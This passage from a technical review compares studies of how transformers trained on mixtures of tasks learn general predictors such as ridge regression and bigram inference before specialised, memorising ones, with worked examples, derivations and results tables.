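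The theory also assumes training on one function class at a time. Applied to a mixture with a shared learning rate, it would suggest that steep families initially produce larger gradients, which is close to an argument from reducible loss. Kim, Panwar and their colleagues train their transformers with Adam, which adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients. This should cancel much of the effect of output scale for a single family, but the relative scale of the families still matters in a mixture, as the dense and sparse linear functions show.

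### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

An experiment to test whether linearity itself matters would give both families the same share of the data, the same noise and the same mean squared output. Both would also have the same number of coefficients, so that the same number of examples determines a function from either. Training would not use a schedule of increasing difficulty. Most of these conditions are easy to meet, but it is harder to prevent a linear rule from partly solving the nonlinear family, as it does for LeakyReLU and cubic functions.

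Rød and colleagues' two families come close. With two inputs, they are

$$f_1(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2,\qquad f_2(x)=\frac{w_1x_1^2+w_2x_2^2}{\sqrt3}$$

Each family has two coefficients, no noise, and a mean squared output of 2. A linear rule explains none of $f_2$, because a squared input is uncorrelated with the input. In the random schedule, both families are equally likely throughout training, although the sequences become longer. But Rød and colleagues report only how the finished networks respond to switches, so their results don't yet show which family the networks learn first.

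Even these families differ in the mean square of their features along each main direction. Squared inputs are always positive, so the features of $f_2$ have mean squares of 4/3 and 2/3 in their two main directions, while the inputs of $f_1$ have a mean square of 1 in both. Linear attention learns directions with larger mean squares first, so this difference alone could make it learn part of the quadratic family early and part of it late. Replacing $x_i^2/\sqrt3$ with $(x_i^2-1)/\sqrt2$ would remove the difference, because these features are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1, like the linear inputs.

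The researchers would then track how far each family's error exceeds that of its best possible predictor, using closely spaced checkpoints and more than one cutoff. They would also train on each family alone to find out whether any order in the mixture reflects how hard each family is or how the two families interact. Changing only each family's share of the data, or only its output scale, would show whether either change can reverse the order.

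None of these studies does all of this. Kim and colleagues come closest on measurement, because they normalise the losses, give the families equal shares of the mixture and time each family separately. But their quadratic functions have 55 coefficients and their linear functions have ten, and this difference alone could explain why linear functions are learned 500 steps earlier in the six-family mixture.

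## Finite task sets: a general predictor before a specialised one

In most of the experiments so far, every training sequence came from a new function or a new chain, so a network gained nothing by storing individual tasks. If the training data reuse a fixed list of tasks, a network can do well in two ways. The general predictor works out each task from the examples alone, including tasks absent from the list. The specialised predictor stores the list and uses the examples only to recognise the task. The specialised predictor has the lower training loss for any finite list, but when the list is neither very short nor very long, networks often resemble the general predictor first and the specialised one later.

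### Deriving the two predictors

In linear regression, the outputs are $y_j=w\cdot x_j$ plus noise of variance σ². Before training, the experimenter draws M weight vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$ from a standard normal distribution, and every training sequence then uses one of them, with new inputs and new noise. A vector w explains the examples with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

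Multiplying this by the prior and averaging w under the resulting distribution gives an estimate $\hat w$, and the prediction for a new input x is $\hat w\cdot x$.

The general predictor ignores the list and takes the standard normal distribution as its prior, which contributes a factor $\exp(-\|w\|^2/2)$. With the example inputs in X and their outputs in y, the product is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(\|y-Xw\|^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2\big)\Big)$$

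The exponent is quadratic in w, so this is again a normal distribution, and its mean is also its peak. Setting the gradient of the exponent to zero gives $X^\top(y-X\hat w)=\sigma^2\hat w$, which rearranges to the ridge regression formula.

The specialised predictor gives each vector on the list the same prior probability and all others none. The average is then a weighted sum:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^M p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

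with the $p_i$ adding up to one.

Suppose the list contains only (2, 1) and (−1, 1), the noise variance is 0.25, and the new input is (1, 1). The table gives both predictors' estimates as examples come in. The last two rows show alternatives for the second example.

| Examples | Ridge estimate | Specialised estimate | Ridge prediction | Specialised prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 1.5 |
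| (1, 0) → 2 | (1.6, 0) | (2, 1) | 1.6 | 3 |
| Then (0, 1) → 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | (2, 1) | 2.4 | 3 |
| Or (0, 1) → −1 | (1.6, −0.8) | (2, 1) | 0.8 | 3 |

The vector (−1, 1) misses the first example by 3, which reduces its relative weight to $e^{-18}$. The specialised predictor therefore fills in the second component from the list, while ridge regression leaves it at zero. If the true vector is (2, 1), the specialised predictor is correct after one example. If it is (2, −1), which isn't on the list, the correct answer is 1 but the specialised predictor still gives 3. Further examples don't help, because the predictor converges to the listed vector closest to the true one.

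The specialised predictor's advantage on listed tasks shrinks as the list grows. By a rough calculation for eight inputs and the same noise, each of the first few examples rules out about four fifths of the remaining vectors. At that rate, singling out one vector takes about three examples for a list of 64 and about seven for a list of 16,384, while ridge regression needs about eight.

### The diversity threshold

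Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on functions of eight inputs, with up to 16 pairs per sequence. With lists of up to about 64 vectors, the trained network matched the specialised predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With longer lists, it moved towards ridge regression. The specialised predictor also does this as the list fills the space, but the network did it with much shorter lists. It also did better on new tasks than a version of the specialised predictor that blurs each stored vector by the best possible amount, so imprecise storage of the list doesn't explain the result.

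They then kept each list fixed and increased the number of training sequences. More training favoured the specialised predictor for lists of up to 16,384 vectors, but from 32,768 vectors upwards it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though ridge regression does not minimise the training loss. It made little difference whether the extra sequences came from larger batches or more steps.

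This threshold depends on the network and the task. It roughly doubled whenever the number of inputs doubled, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, lowered it. In a four-layer network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 vectors, and making the network wider or deeper raised it. Other kinds of diversity matter besides the number of tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) uses a different measure for linear functions and also finds a transition from specialised to general solutions as diversity increases.

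When Raventós and colleagues trained the four-layer network on shorter lists, the number of steps it took to get closest to ridge regression grew as $M^{0.47}$. With a list four times as long, the network therefore took about 1.9 times as many steps to reach the point where it began to turn away. With lists of more than 1,024 vectors, it kept getting closer for all 2 million steps. The learning rate decreased towards the end of each run, so the network might still turn away later under a different schedule.

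### Ridge regression first, the stored tasks later

Panwar and colleagues first noticed this turn, and Carroll and colleagues later studied it in detail. They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, again with eight inputs and up to 16 pairs per sequence. The lists ranged in length from one vector to 32,768, and each contained all the shorter ones. In one further run, they drew a new vector for every sequence.

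They measured the loss on new tasks drawn from the standard normal distribution, for which ridge regression is optimal. If this loss falls and then rises while the training loss keeps improving, the network has probably moved toward the general predictor and then away from it. The table groups the runs by list length.

| Number of tasks | Step with lowest loss on new tasks | Course of that loss | Finished network resembles |
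| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | 0–40 | No real dip towards ridge | Specialised predictor |
| 6 and 8 | 1,360 and 1,860 | Partial dip, then a rise | Specialised predictor |
| 16–46 | 2,570–3,300 | Falls towards ridge, then rises | Specialised predictor |
| 64–128 | 9,200–14,700 | Falls towards ridge, then rises | Specialised predictor |
| 182 and 256 | 24,900 and 29,700 | Falls, then rises partway | Something in between |
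| 362–724 | 28,300–39,900 | Falls and stays low | Ridge regression |
| 1,024 or more | 138,000–150,000 | Falls and stays low | Ridge regression |

The networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks therefore resembled ridge regression first and the specialised predictor later. In the runs with 362 to 724 tasks, loss on new tasks was lowest in the first third of training, but the networks still resembled ridge regression at the end. An early minimum in this loss is therefore not enough to establish a switch to the specialised predictor.

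A network can also get worse on new tasks without becoming more like the specialised predictor. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared outputs on a task that all the lists contain. They gave every checkpoint the same 512 sequences from this task, and each checkpoint made 8,192 predictions. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these predictions varied most across all checkpoints and runs. The second direction corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and the specialised predictor, although neither predictor was part of the analysis.

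Along these directions, networks trained on short task lists moved straight to the specialised predictor. The longer the list, the further a network's path bent towards ridge regression before turning back. Networks trained on lists longer than the threshold moved to ridge regression and stayed there. Predictions made after two to four examples contributed most to the second direction.

The curved paths alone would be weak evidence, because the first two principal components cover only 27.5% of the variance and principal component analysis can produce such curves from random drift. Carroll and colleagues trust the bend because it coincides with the minimum in the loss on new tasks. They also measured the distances to both reference predictors directly, and these support the same sequence.

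The step counts are less general than the sequence. All runs started from the same random weights, so they don't show how much the timing varies between seeds. The learning rate also rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps, and every run with 16 to 128 tasks reached its turning point during this period. From step 2,570 to step 14,700, the step count grows by a factor of 5.7, but the sum of the learning rates grows by a factor of 33.

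Carroll and colleagues' networks stopped specialising at a few hundred tasks, while Raventós and colleagues' four-layer network did so at a few thousand. Carroll and colleagues used a shallower, much wider architecture and data with half the noise variance. The two groups also define the threshold differently. Carroll and colleagues look at which predictor the finished network resembles, while Raventós and colleagues look at the direction in which additional data moves the network.

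Frequency and reducible loss both fit the order at intermediate list lengths. Ridge regression lowers the loss in every sequence, while each stored vector is useful in only 1/M of sequences. By another rough calculation, ridge regression removes about two thirds of the initial loss, averaged over the 16 predictions in Carroll and colleagues' setup, so the list can remove at most the remaining third. If we instead rank the two predictors by their total reduction in loss, the specialised one should come first. The same ambiguity arose with single-token and pair counts in Markov chains.

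### Four predictors for a finite set of Markov chains

With a finite list of Markov chains, the network can differ both in whether it uses the list and in which counts it uses. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, by Park, Lubana and colleagues, combines these two choices into four predictors. Two of them are the unigram and bigram predictors, which the paper calls inference because they estimate the probabilities from the context alone. The other two, called retrieval, identify the chain and then use its stored transition probabilities:

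$$p(x_{t+1}=j)\propto\sum_n q_n\,L_n\,T_n(x_t,j)$$

Here $q_n$ is the share of training sequences that come from chain n, and $T_n(i,j)$ is that chain's probability of moving from token i to token j. The factor $L_n$ measures how well the chain fits the context. Unigram retrieval computes it by multiplying the chain's long-run shares of all the tokens in the context, while bigram retrieval multiplies the chain's probabilities for all the transitions. Bigram retrieval is the specialised predictor for this task, and bigram inference is the general one.

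For example, suppose the list has two equally common chains on two tokens. One switches tokens with probability 0.9, and the other repeats the current token with probability 0.9. After the context 1 2 1 2 1 2 1, the four predictors give the following probabilities for token 2.

| | Unigram | Bigram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Retrieval | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Unigram retrieval can't distinguish the chains, because both produce each token half the time in the long run, so it averages 0.9 and 0.1. Bigram retrieval identifies the switching chain with almost complete certainty.

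Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 512-token sequences from lists of 4 to 2,048 chains, with a vocabulary of ten tokens. They shuffled the context to test whether the network used pair counts. To test for retrieval, they gave it sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predicted transition probabilities were closer to those of the training chains than to those of an equal number of random chains. They also fitted a weighted average of the four predictors to the network's output at each checkpoint, and the fit was almost exact.

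With 64 chains, the largest weight went first to unigram inference, then to bigram inference and, from about step 1,000, increasingly to bigram retrieval. With 128 chains, the error on both training chains and new ones dropped at about step 600, but the error on new chains later rose again. The network relied on retrieval when there were few chains and kept using bigram inference when there were many.

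Park and colleagues fitted the weights only on training chains, but the weighted averages also predicted the error on new chains. This suggests that the averages describe more than the outputs used for the fit. The researchers also found some evidence inside the network, where they could reconstruct stored transition probabilities from MLP neurons during the retrieval phases but not during bigram inference.

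The boundaries between these phases shifted with the width of the embeddings and the number of tokens. Making the embeddings four times wider raised the number of chains needed for a bigram-inference phase from 64 to 1,024. With two tokens instead of ten, this phase almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A two-token chain has only 2 free parameters, compared with 90 for a ten-token chain, so it is much easier to store.

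In another run, each token also encoded the transition that led to it, so the network could count transitions without a separate attention step to fetch the previous token. The unigram-retrieval phase did not appear in this run. Pair counts still had more entries than single-token counts, but the network needed a simpler circuit to collect them than before. This favours circuit complexity over the number of counts as an explanation for why the network usually learns single-token statistics first.

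### Separate circuits for counting and recognising

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced the phases in a two-layer transformer and found a different circuit in each. The four predictors alone could not show this, because they describe only outputs, and a network could in principle move between them by adjusting a single circuit. They traced each circuit by replacing the signal between two parts of the network with its average over many sequences and measuring how much the output changed.

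For unigram inference, the first attention layer averages over the whole context, and the first MLP turns the token frequencies into a prediction that hardly depends on the current token. For unigram retrieval, the network computes the same average, but the MLPs combine it with the current token to look up a stored set of transition probabilities.

Both bigram circuits begin by attending to the previous token. The one for bigram inference is essentially Edelman and colleagues' statistical induction head. In bigram retrieval, the second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole context instead of matching the current token. Gibson and colleagues describe this circuit as

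$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat p_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

The first layer converts each pair of neighbouring tokens $s_{i-1},s_i$ into a code λ, and the second attention layer averages these codes into a task vector φ. The second MLP, ψ, computes the prediction from φ and the current token. The circuit also needs an MLP before the averaging step, because if λ were a sum of separate terms for the two tokens, its average would depend only on single-token frequencies.

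To test this description, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then predicted with the first chain's transition probabilities. During training, the task vectors for different chains became easier to tell apart and carried more and more information about which chain had produced the sequence.

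Switching from the general to the specialised predictor therefore requires the network to do more than gradually reweight its counts. The second attention layer has to stop matching tokens and start averaging, and the MLPs have to store the chains. The network can keep the previous-token step, which both circuits use.

In these experiments, the general predictor appeared temporarily when the list had between roughly 94 and 7,000 chains, though the upper figure is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the start of bigram inference until the training loss fell below that of the bigram predictor, which the network can achieve only by making some use of the list. For K chains, this time grew roughly as $(7000-K)^{-2}$, so it would be 36 times as long for 6,000 chains as for 1,000. A separate estimate, based on the fraction of chains the network had memorised, gave a similar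 upper limit.

### When the order is absent or reversed

With fewer than about 94 chains, Gibson and colleagues' networks went from unigram inference to unigram retrieval and then gradually to bigram retrieval. They never learned bigram inference, the general predictor. Unigram inference doesn't depend on the list of training chains either, but it isn't the best predictor for new chains. At 94 chains, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Some of 64 runs developed an induction head early, others still hadn't after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between.

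Park and colleagues also report runs in which retrieval came first. In their tests, a network trained at medium diversity began with retrieval, changed to inference and then slowly returned to retrieval. In a run with 128 chains and learned position embeddings, unigram retrieval dominated long before either bigram predictor became important. The loss on training chains fell too smoothly to reveal the later changes.

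These results differ from Gibson and colleagues' finding that unigram inference comes first for nearly every list length. Measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Gibson and colleagues note that both unigram predictors are close to a uniform guess when the list is long, so an early checkpoint can resemble both. This makes the label of the earliest phase uncertain but doesn't explain a long period of unigram retrieval.

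Classification tasks show more clearly how memorising can prevent generalisation. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, drew K random items and gave each a random label, +1 or −1. Each training sequence shows 100 labelled items and then repeats one of them without its label. The network can predict the missing label by copying it from the context, which also works for new items, or by recalling it from its weights. To separate the two, Nguyen and Reddy tested copying on new items and recall on training items that didn't appear in the context.

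With K well below 10,000, their one-layer transformer learned to recall the labels and never learned to copy. With K well above 10,000, it suddenly learned to copy and showed no recall within the usual length of training. Near the threshold, the result depended on the seed. The "transition from memorization to generalization" in the title therefore refers to a difference between networks trained on fewer and more items, not to a single network that first memorises and then generalises.

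The two solutions compete more directly here than in regression. The answer is always in the context, so copying alone can solve every training sequence, and perfect recall can too. Once a network has fully learned either one, learning the other would barely reduce the loss. With a long list of regression tasks, by contrast, the specialised predictor can still improve on ridge regression when there are few examples.

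Nguyen and Reddy also tested contexts that each contained exactly 50 labels of each kind. Many more runs failed to learn copying, and the threshold rose greatly. In ordinary contexts, the more common label is slightly more likely to be the right answer, and their analysis suggests that this weak cue pushes the attention head towards copying. A crude partial solution therefore helps the network find the general one. Edelman and colleagues, by contrast, found that networks learned pair counts faster when the Markov chains had no useful unigram signal.

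Above the threshold, the network can still lose its ability to copy if training continues long enough. Nguyen and Reddy saw this only when they regularised the attention weights more heavily than the MLP. Once the MLP has slowly memorised the labels, the heavier penalty on attention pushes the network to stop copying. In the regression experiments, Carroll and colleagues used no explicit regularisation, but the networks still specialised because this lowered the training loss.

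Transformers can also learn in the fully reversed order, which is called grokking. In modular arithmetic, a transformer can first memorise the answers in its training set and much later learn a method that also works for unseen sums. Carroll and colleagues point out that in this case both solutions fit the training data equally well and the later one is simpler.

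## Two explanations of why the general predictor comes first

Unlike in grokking, when the task list is finite, the predictor learned later has the lower training loss. Wurgaft and colleagues explain why networks learn the general predictor first and then replace it in terms of a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate how much data a learner needs for each predictor.

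### A posterior over predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's output as a weighted average of the specialised predictor M and the general predictor G:

$$h=p\,M+(1-p)\,G,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

Both predictors already apply Bayes' rule to the examples in the context. The model applies it a second time, to the choice between the two predictors, with the training sequences as evidence. The weight p is then the posterior probability of M, and η is the logarithm of the odds in its favour. After n training steps on a list of D tasks,

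$$\eta(n,D)=\gamma\,n^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G-L_M)\;-\;\ln 2\,\big(C_M^{\beta}-C_G^{\beta}\big)$$

where L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks and C is the length of its description in bits.

The left-hand term is the evidence. An ideal learner's log-odds would grow by the loss difference with every sequence, but networks learn less from each one. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a network's loss approaches its final value as $n^{-\alpha}$, and conclude that the effective number of sequences grows as $\gamma n^{1-\alpha}$. The derivation is loose, since it divides the network's accumulated excess loss by the loss of one predictor but uses the same constant for both predictors. So α and γ are best treated as fitted parameters that describe how fast the evidence builds up.

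The right-hand term is the complexity penalty, which stays constant during training. It comes from a prior that gives each predictor a probability proportional to $2^{-C^\beta}$. To estimate C, the researchers wrote each predictor as a Python program, added any data it needs, such as the list of tasks, compressed the result with four standard algorithms, and took the smallest file size. The general predictor's program is the same for every list, while the specialised predictor's file grows with the number of tasks. The exponent β sets how heavily the network penalises extra length.

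For example, suppose the penalty is 10, the specialised predictor's loss is lower by 0.1 per sequence, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. After 2,500 steps, the evidence is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so η is −5 and the specialised predictor gets a weight of 0.7%. The weights are equal after 10,000 steps. After 22,500 steps, η is +5 and the specialised predictor gets 99.3%. If α were zero, a learner that made full use of each sequence would reach equal weights after 100 steps.

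Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$n^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,(C_M^\beta-C_G^\beta)}{\gamma\,(L_G-L_M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

A longer list raises the penalty. It also shrinks the loss advantage, because the two predictors become more alike. In the example, doubling the penalty to 20 and halving the advantage to 0.05 would delay the switch from 10,000 to 160,000 steps. With a very short list, the penalty is so small that the specialised predictor dominates almost immediately.

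### How well the formula fits trained networks

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings, with lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks. In the first, each task is an urn holding 8 to 16 types of ball in fixed proportions, and each sequence is drawn from one urn. The general predictor here is the unigram predictor. The second setting is noisy linear regression, and the third is Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task with noise added to the items.

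They repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, context length, number of dimensions and MLP width. For each combination, they fitted α, β and γ to the outputs of 11 networks with different list lengths, using 80% of the pairs of list length and training step. The formula also closely predicted the outputs for the remaining 20%. Fitting separate weights at every checkpoint, as Park and colleagues did for their four Markov predictors, would often have required more than 900 parameters.

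The table gives the average match with the networks' predictions, and the correlation between p and the relative distance $d_{\text{rel}}$ measured on the networks.

| Setting | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation of p with relative distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | 0.97 (R²) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |

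Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without β the formula penalised complexity far too heavily, and without α it switched to the specialised predictor much too soon. The fitted β fell exponentially as the MLP became wider, which suggests that the penalty for storing the list is smaller in larger networks.

This is impressive for three parameters, but the formula only describes how a network moves between G and M. It doesn't explain how the network acquired G, or why it acquired G instead of some other predictor that fits the data imperfectly. At n = 0 the formula gives nearly all the weight to G, while an untrained network can't do either task, so Wurgaft and colleagues apply it only once the network's outputs are close to some mixture of the two predictors.

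The evidence that description length is the relevant kind of complexity is also weak. For 16-dimensional classification with a short task list, the compressed programs for the two predictors were about equally long, but the networks clearly preferred the specialised predictor. The researchers multiplied the size of the general predictor's code by 5 in these cases to get a good fit. The measure also ignores the code inside library functions, so inverting a matrix for ridge regression adds only one line, however hard it is for a transformer. When there are many tasks, the stored list makes up most of $C_M$, so the fitted exponent makes the penalty roughly a power of D. Another measure that grows as a power of the list length would probably fit about as well.

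The researchers tested the predicted switching times separately on urns. To observe the switch with long lists, they trained networks for 2 million steps on 256 urns and 10 million on 512, with a decreasing learning rate. The switching time grew faster than the number of urns, as predicted. But for the two longest lists, the networks moved towards the specialised predictor more slowly than the formula implies.

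### How much data each predictor needs

Cagnetta and Christensen study the urn task as a simple model of text. The task has K words and D topics. Each topic is a probability distribution over the words, drawn uniformly from all such distributions. The training data consist of N documents of T words each. Each document has one randomly chosen topic, and its words are drawn independently from that topic.

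The general predictor is again the unigram predictor with one added to each count, and the specialised predictor averages the stored topics. Two random topics differ by a KL divergence of about 1 nat, so the specialised predictor needs about ln D words to identify the topic, or about 6 words when D = 512. The general predictor has to estimate the whole distribution from the document, so it needs on the order of K words to improve much on a uniform guess.

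A learner can't use the specialised predictor until it has estimated the topics from the training documents. Estimating a distribution over K words from m observed words leaves an average excess loss of about (K − 1)/(2m), if m is large. The training data contain about NT/D words per topic, so the excess loss is

$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}\approx\frac{DK}{2NT}$$

This argument assumes that the learner can tell which documents share a topic. Cagnetta and Christensen prove the same leading term for a Bayesian learner that must also infer this. No learner given the same documents can do better than this one on average over random topics.

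For the general predictor, they consider a learner that has to learn how word counts translate into probabilities. If the rule is linear apart from the final normalisation, it has a K × K matrix, with one entry for the effect of each word's count on each word's probability, plus K constants. The correct matrix is the identity and the correct constants are 1, but the learner has to estimate them from the data. Estimating these roughly K² numbers adds $K^2/(2NT)$ to the loss. This doesn't depend on the number of topics, because documents on every topic help to estimate the same matrix.

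The rule becomes worthwhile when this cost falls below its average gain g over a uniform guess, which happens at about

$$N_{\text{gen}}=\frac{K^2}{2Tg}$$

documents. For the specialised predictor, the corresponding scale is $N_{\text{spec}}=DK/T$, where the number of training words equals the number of parameters in the topics. The general predictor comes first if D is well above K/(2g).

### The scales for 512 topics

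For K = 32, D = 512 and T = 128, the exact formula for the general predictor's loss gives g ≈ 0.23 nats per word. Then $N_{\text{gen}}$ is 1,024/(2 × 128 × 0.23), or about 17 documents, and $N_{\text{spec}}$ is 512 × 32/128 = 128 documents. The general predictor comes first only if the number of topics is well above 69, and here it is 512.

The two scales use different criteria, however. At 128 documents, the leading term of the specialised predictor's loss from estimation error is still 0.5 nats per word, more than the roughly 0.36 nats it could gain over a uniform guess even with perfectly known topics. For each predictor, the table subtracts the loss from estimation error from the gain, using only the leading terms.

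| Documents | General predictor, net gain (nats per word) | Specialised predictor, net gain (nats per word) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 0.00 | Negative |
| 128 | 0.20 | Negative |
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

By this calculation, the specialised predictor overtakes the general one at about 500 documents. The leading terms are unreliable where the net gain is negative, because a sensible learner would do no worse than guessing uniformly.

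Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on data with these values of K, D and T. As the number of documents grew, the losses on training topics and new topics at first fell together towards the general predictor's loss. With still more documents, the loss on training topics kept falling while the loss on new topics rose.

They also varied K, D and T. The loss curves for training topics coincided when plotted against NT/(DK), and the excess loss shrank in inverse proportion to this ratio, as the theory predicts. The early improvement on new topics began at the same point for every D once they divided the number of documents by K²/g. The linear dependence on D wasn't guaranteed, because classical methods that reconstruct topics from word-pair frequencies need a number of samples that grows as D².

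The theory has no constants fitted to the networks' outputs. But the researchers used the validation loss to choose the width, batch size, learning rate and length of training separately for each combination of K, D, T and N, so that data would limit performance rather than network size or training time. The selected width increased with the number of topics, so a network of fixed size might specialise later or never.

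The two scales also apply to different learners. The Bayesian learner knows that topics are drawn uniformly, so it would use the general predictor before seeing any training documents. The other learner needs 17 documents because it has to estimate the matrix. Cagnetta and Christensen haven't proved that a transformer learns the counting rule this way, although the matching curves support it.

### Training steps and corpus size

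Wurgaft and colleagues tracked the order over training steps. Every step used new sequences, so the amount of data grew with the number of steps. Cagnetta and Christensen instead varied the size of a fixed corpus. They trained separate networks for each corpus size, with repeated passes over the same documents, and recorded the loss on training topics at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Choosing this checkpoint avoids networks that have started to memorise individual documents, which is different from storing the topics.

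The difference matters because the networks trained on new sequences soon had far more data than the specialised predictor needs. With 512 urns, 8 types of ball and sequences of 128 draws, DK/T is 32 sequences, half of one training batch. The network receives 100 times that much data in 50 steps, yet Wurgaft and colleagues trained theirs for 10 million steps to observe the switch. A shortage of data can't explain such a long general phase, so most of the delay must come from how slowly gradient descent builds and fills the specialised predictor. The posterior formula fits this delay by adjusting α and γ, but doesn't explain it.

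The same objection applies to the regression and Markov-chain experiments that drew new sequences at every step. The corpus theory predicts which predictor a well-tuned network can reach with the available data, but not when during training a network will switch. Cagnetta and Christensen leave the training dynamics for future work.

Their results hint that the two orders can occur together. On large corpora, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did poorly on new topics. But when they picked the checkpoint with the lowest loss on new topics, that loss stayed low even for large corpora. Some of these networks therefore probably passed close to the general predictor before specialising, although the paper doesn't report the steps at which this happened. Tracking both distances within one run on, say, 2,000 documents would show whether it did.

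### Whether the general phase always ends

Carroll and colleagues offer a third reading, based on the shape of the loss near each solution. In Bayesian inference over a network's weights, the log-odds in favour of ridge regression are approximately

$$\Delta\lambda\,\ln n-\Delta\ell\,n$$

where n is the number of training sequences, Δℓ is the specialised solution's loss advantage and Δλ is the amount by which its local learning coefficient is higher. If Δλ is 20 and Δℓ is 0.01, ridge regression is favoured up to about 20,000 sequences. In the finished networks, the estimated coefficient for the specialised solution was lower than for ridge regression when the list was short, and overtook it around the list lengths where the temporary ridge phase appeared. Above 32 tasks it stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues hadn't expected. The formula describes Bayesian inference rather than gradient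 descent, so they use it only for qualitative predictions.

All three accounts imply that the specialised predictor eventually wins for any finite list, given enough data, enough training and a large enough network. Experiments don't clearly confirm this. Carroll and colleagues found that networks trained on 362 or more tasks never left ridge regression, and they had no firm explanation. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated an upper limit of about 7,000 Markov chains, which would mean that networks trained on longer lists never leave the general predictor. The posterior formula instead gives a finite switching time for every list on which the specialised predictor has an advantage.

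Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the diversity threshold reported by Raventós and colleagues is only a long delay. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both predictors over 100,000 steps, but faster towards the specialised one, so the relative distance rose. This shows that the networks were learning something about the list, but not that they would ever leave ridge regression, because their distance from it was still shrinking. In other runs with a constant learning rate, the relative distance levelled off well short of its value for the specialised predictor. A decreasing learning rate sometimes removed this plateau, but the effect was fragile. In one regression setting, the effect appeared with 500 warm-up steps and disappeared with 5,000.

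### Description length, parameters and frequency

Both main accounts treat the specialised predictor as complex because it has to store about DK numbers, but they measure the general predictor's complexity differently. The description-length account treats the add-one rule as a program, which is a few lines long for any K, while the corpus theory treats it as a matrix of about K² entries that the learner has to estimate. With 32 topics and 32 words, the specialised predictor's list and the general predictor's matrix have almost the same number of parameters, so the corpus theory predicts no general phase. Description length still favours the general predictor there, although the specialised predictor's larger loss advantage might make the general phase too short to notice.

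Adding topics makes the list longer and each topic rarer, so neither account separates complexity from frequency. Reducible loss gives the same order if it is assigned to single components, as with ridge regression and stored tasks. With 512 topics, the general rule lowers the loss by 0.23 nats per word across all documents. Knowing one topic lowers it by about 0.13 nats more, but only in one document out of 512, so the average reduction is about 0.00025 nats per word.

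Giving topics different frequencies would help to separate these factors, because all topics have the same number of parameters. If the argument from words per topic is right, a topic that appears a tenth as often needs ten times as many documents before the learner knows it equally well. Cagnetta and Christensen gave all their topics the same frequency, so their experiments don't test this.

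## Parity tasks of equal difficulty and unequal frequency

Isolating the effect of frequency requires tasks that are equally hard but unequally common. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built such a mixture from parity tasks. The parity of a group of bits is 0 if the group contains an even number of 1s and 1 if the number is odd.

Every input consists of a row of control bits followed by random task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position identifies the subtask. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the correct answer is their parity.

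Suppose there are three subtasks and eight task bits. Subtask 1 uses positions 1, 3 and 8, and subtask 2 uses positions 2, 5 and 7. Take an input with control bits 0 1 0 and task bits 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0. The second control bit is on, so the answer is the parity of positions 2, 5 and 7. They hold 1, 0 and 1, which is an even number of 1s, so the answer is 0. If the control bits were 1 0 0 instead, the answer would be the parity of positions 1, 3 and 8. They hold 1, 0 and 0, so the answer would be 1.

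The network must learn which positions belong to each subtask from labeled examples. Finding two of the three positions doesn't improve its predictions, because the third bit still flips the answer half the time. Unlike with Markov chains, there is therefore no cruder rule to learn first. The task also involves no in-context learning, since the positions never change and the network can store them in its weights.

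The probability of subtask i is proportional to $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and α = 0.4, so the first subtask gets about 35% of the inputs, the tenth 1.4% and the hundredth 0.05%. A batch of 20,000 inputs has about 6,900, 275 and 11 examples of these subtasks, and about one example of the 500th.

The subtasks are interchangeable except in frequency, because renumbering the task bits turns any one of them into any other. The random starting weights may make one subtask easier to learn in a particular run, but an order that recurs across runs has to come from frequency or from something that varies with it, such as reducible loss. Guessing gives a loss of ln 2 on every subtask and a full solution gives a loss of zero, so the reducible loss of subtask i is $p_i\ln 2$, where $p_i$ is its frequency. The design therefore separates frequency from simplicity,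 however simplicity is measured, but not from reducible loss.

### Sudden drops and a smooth total

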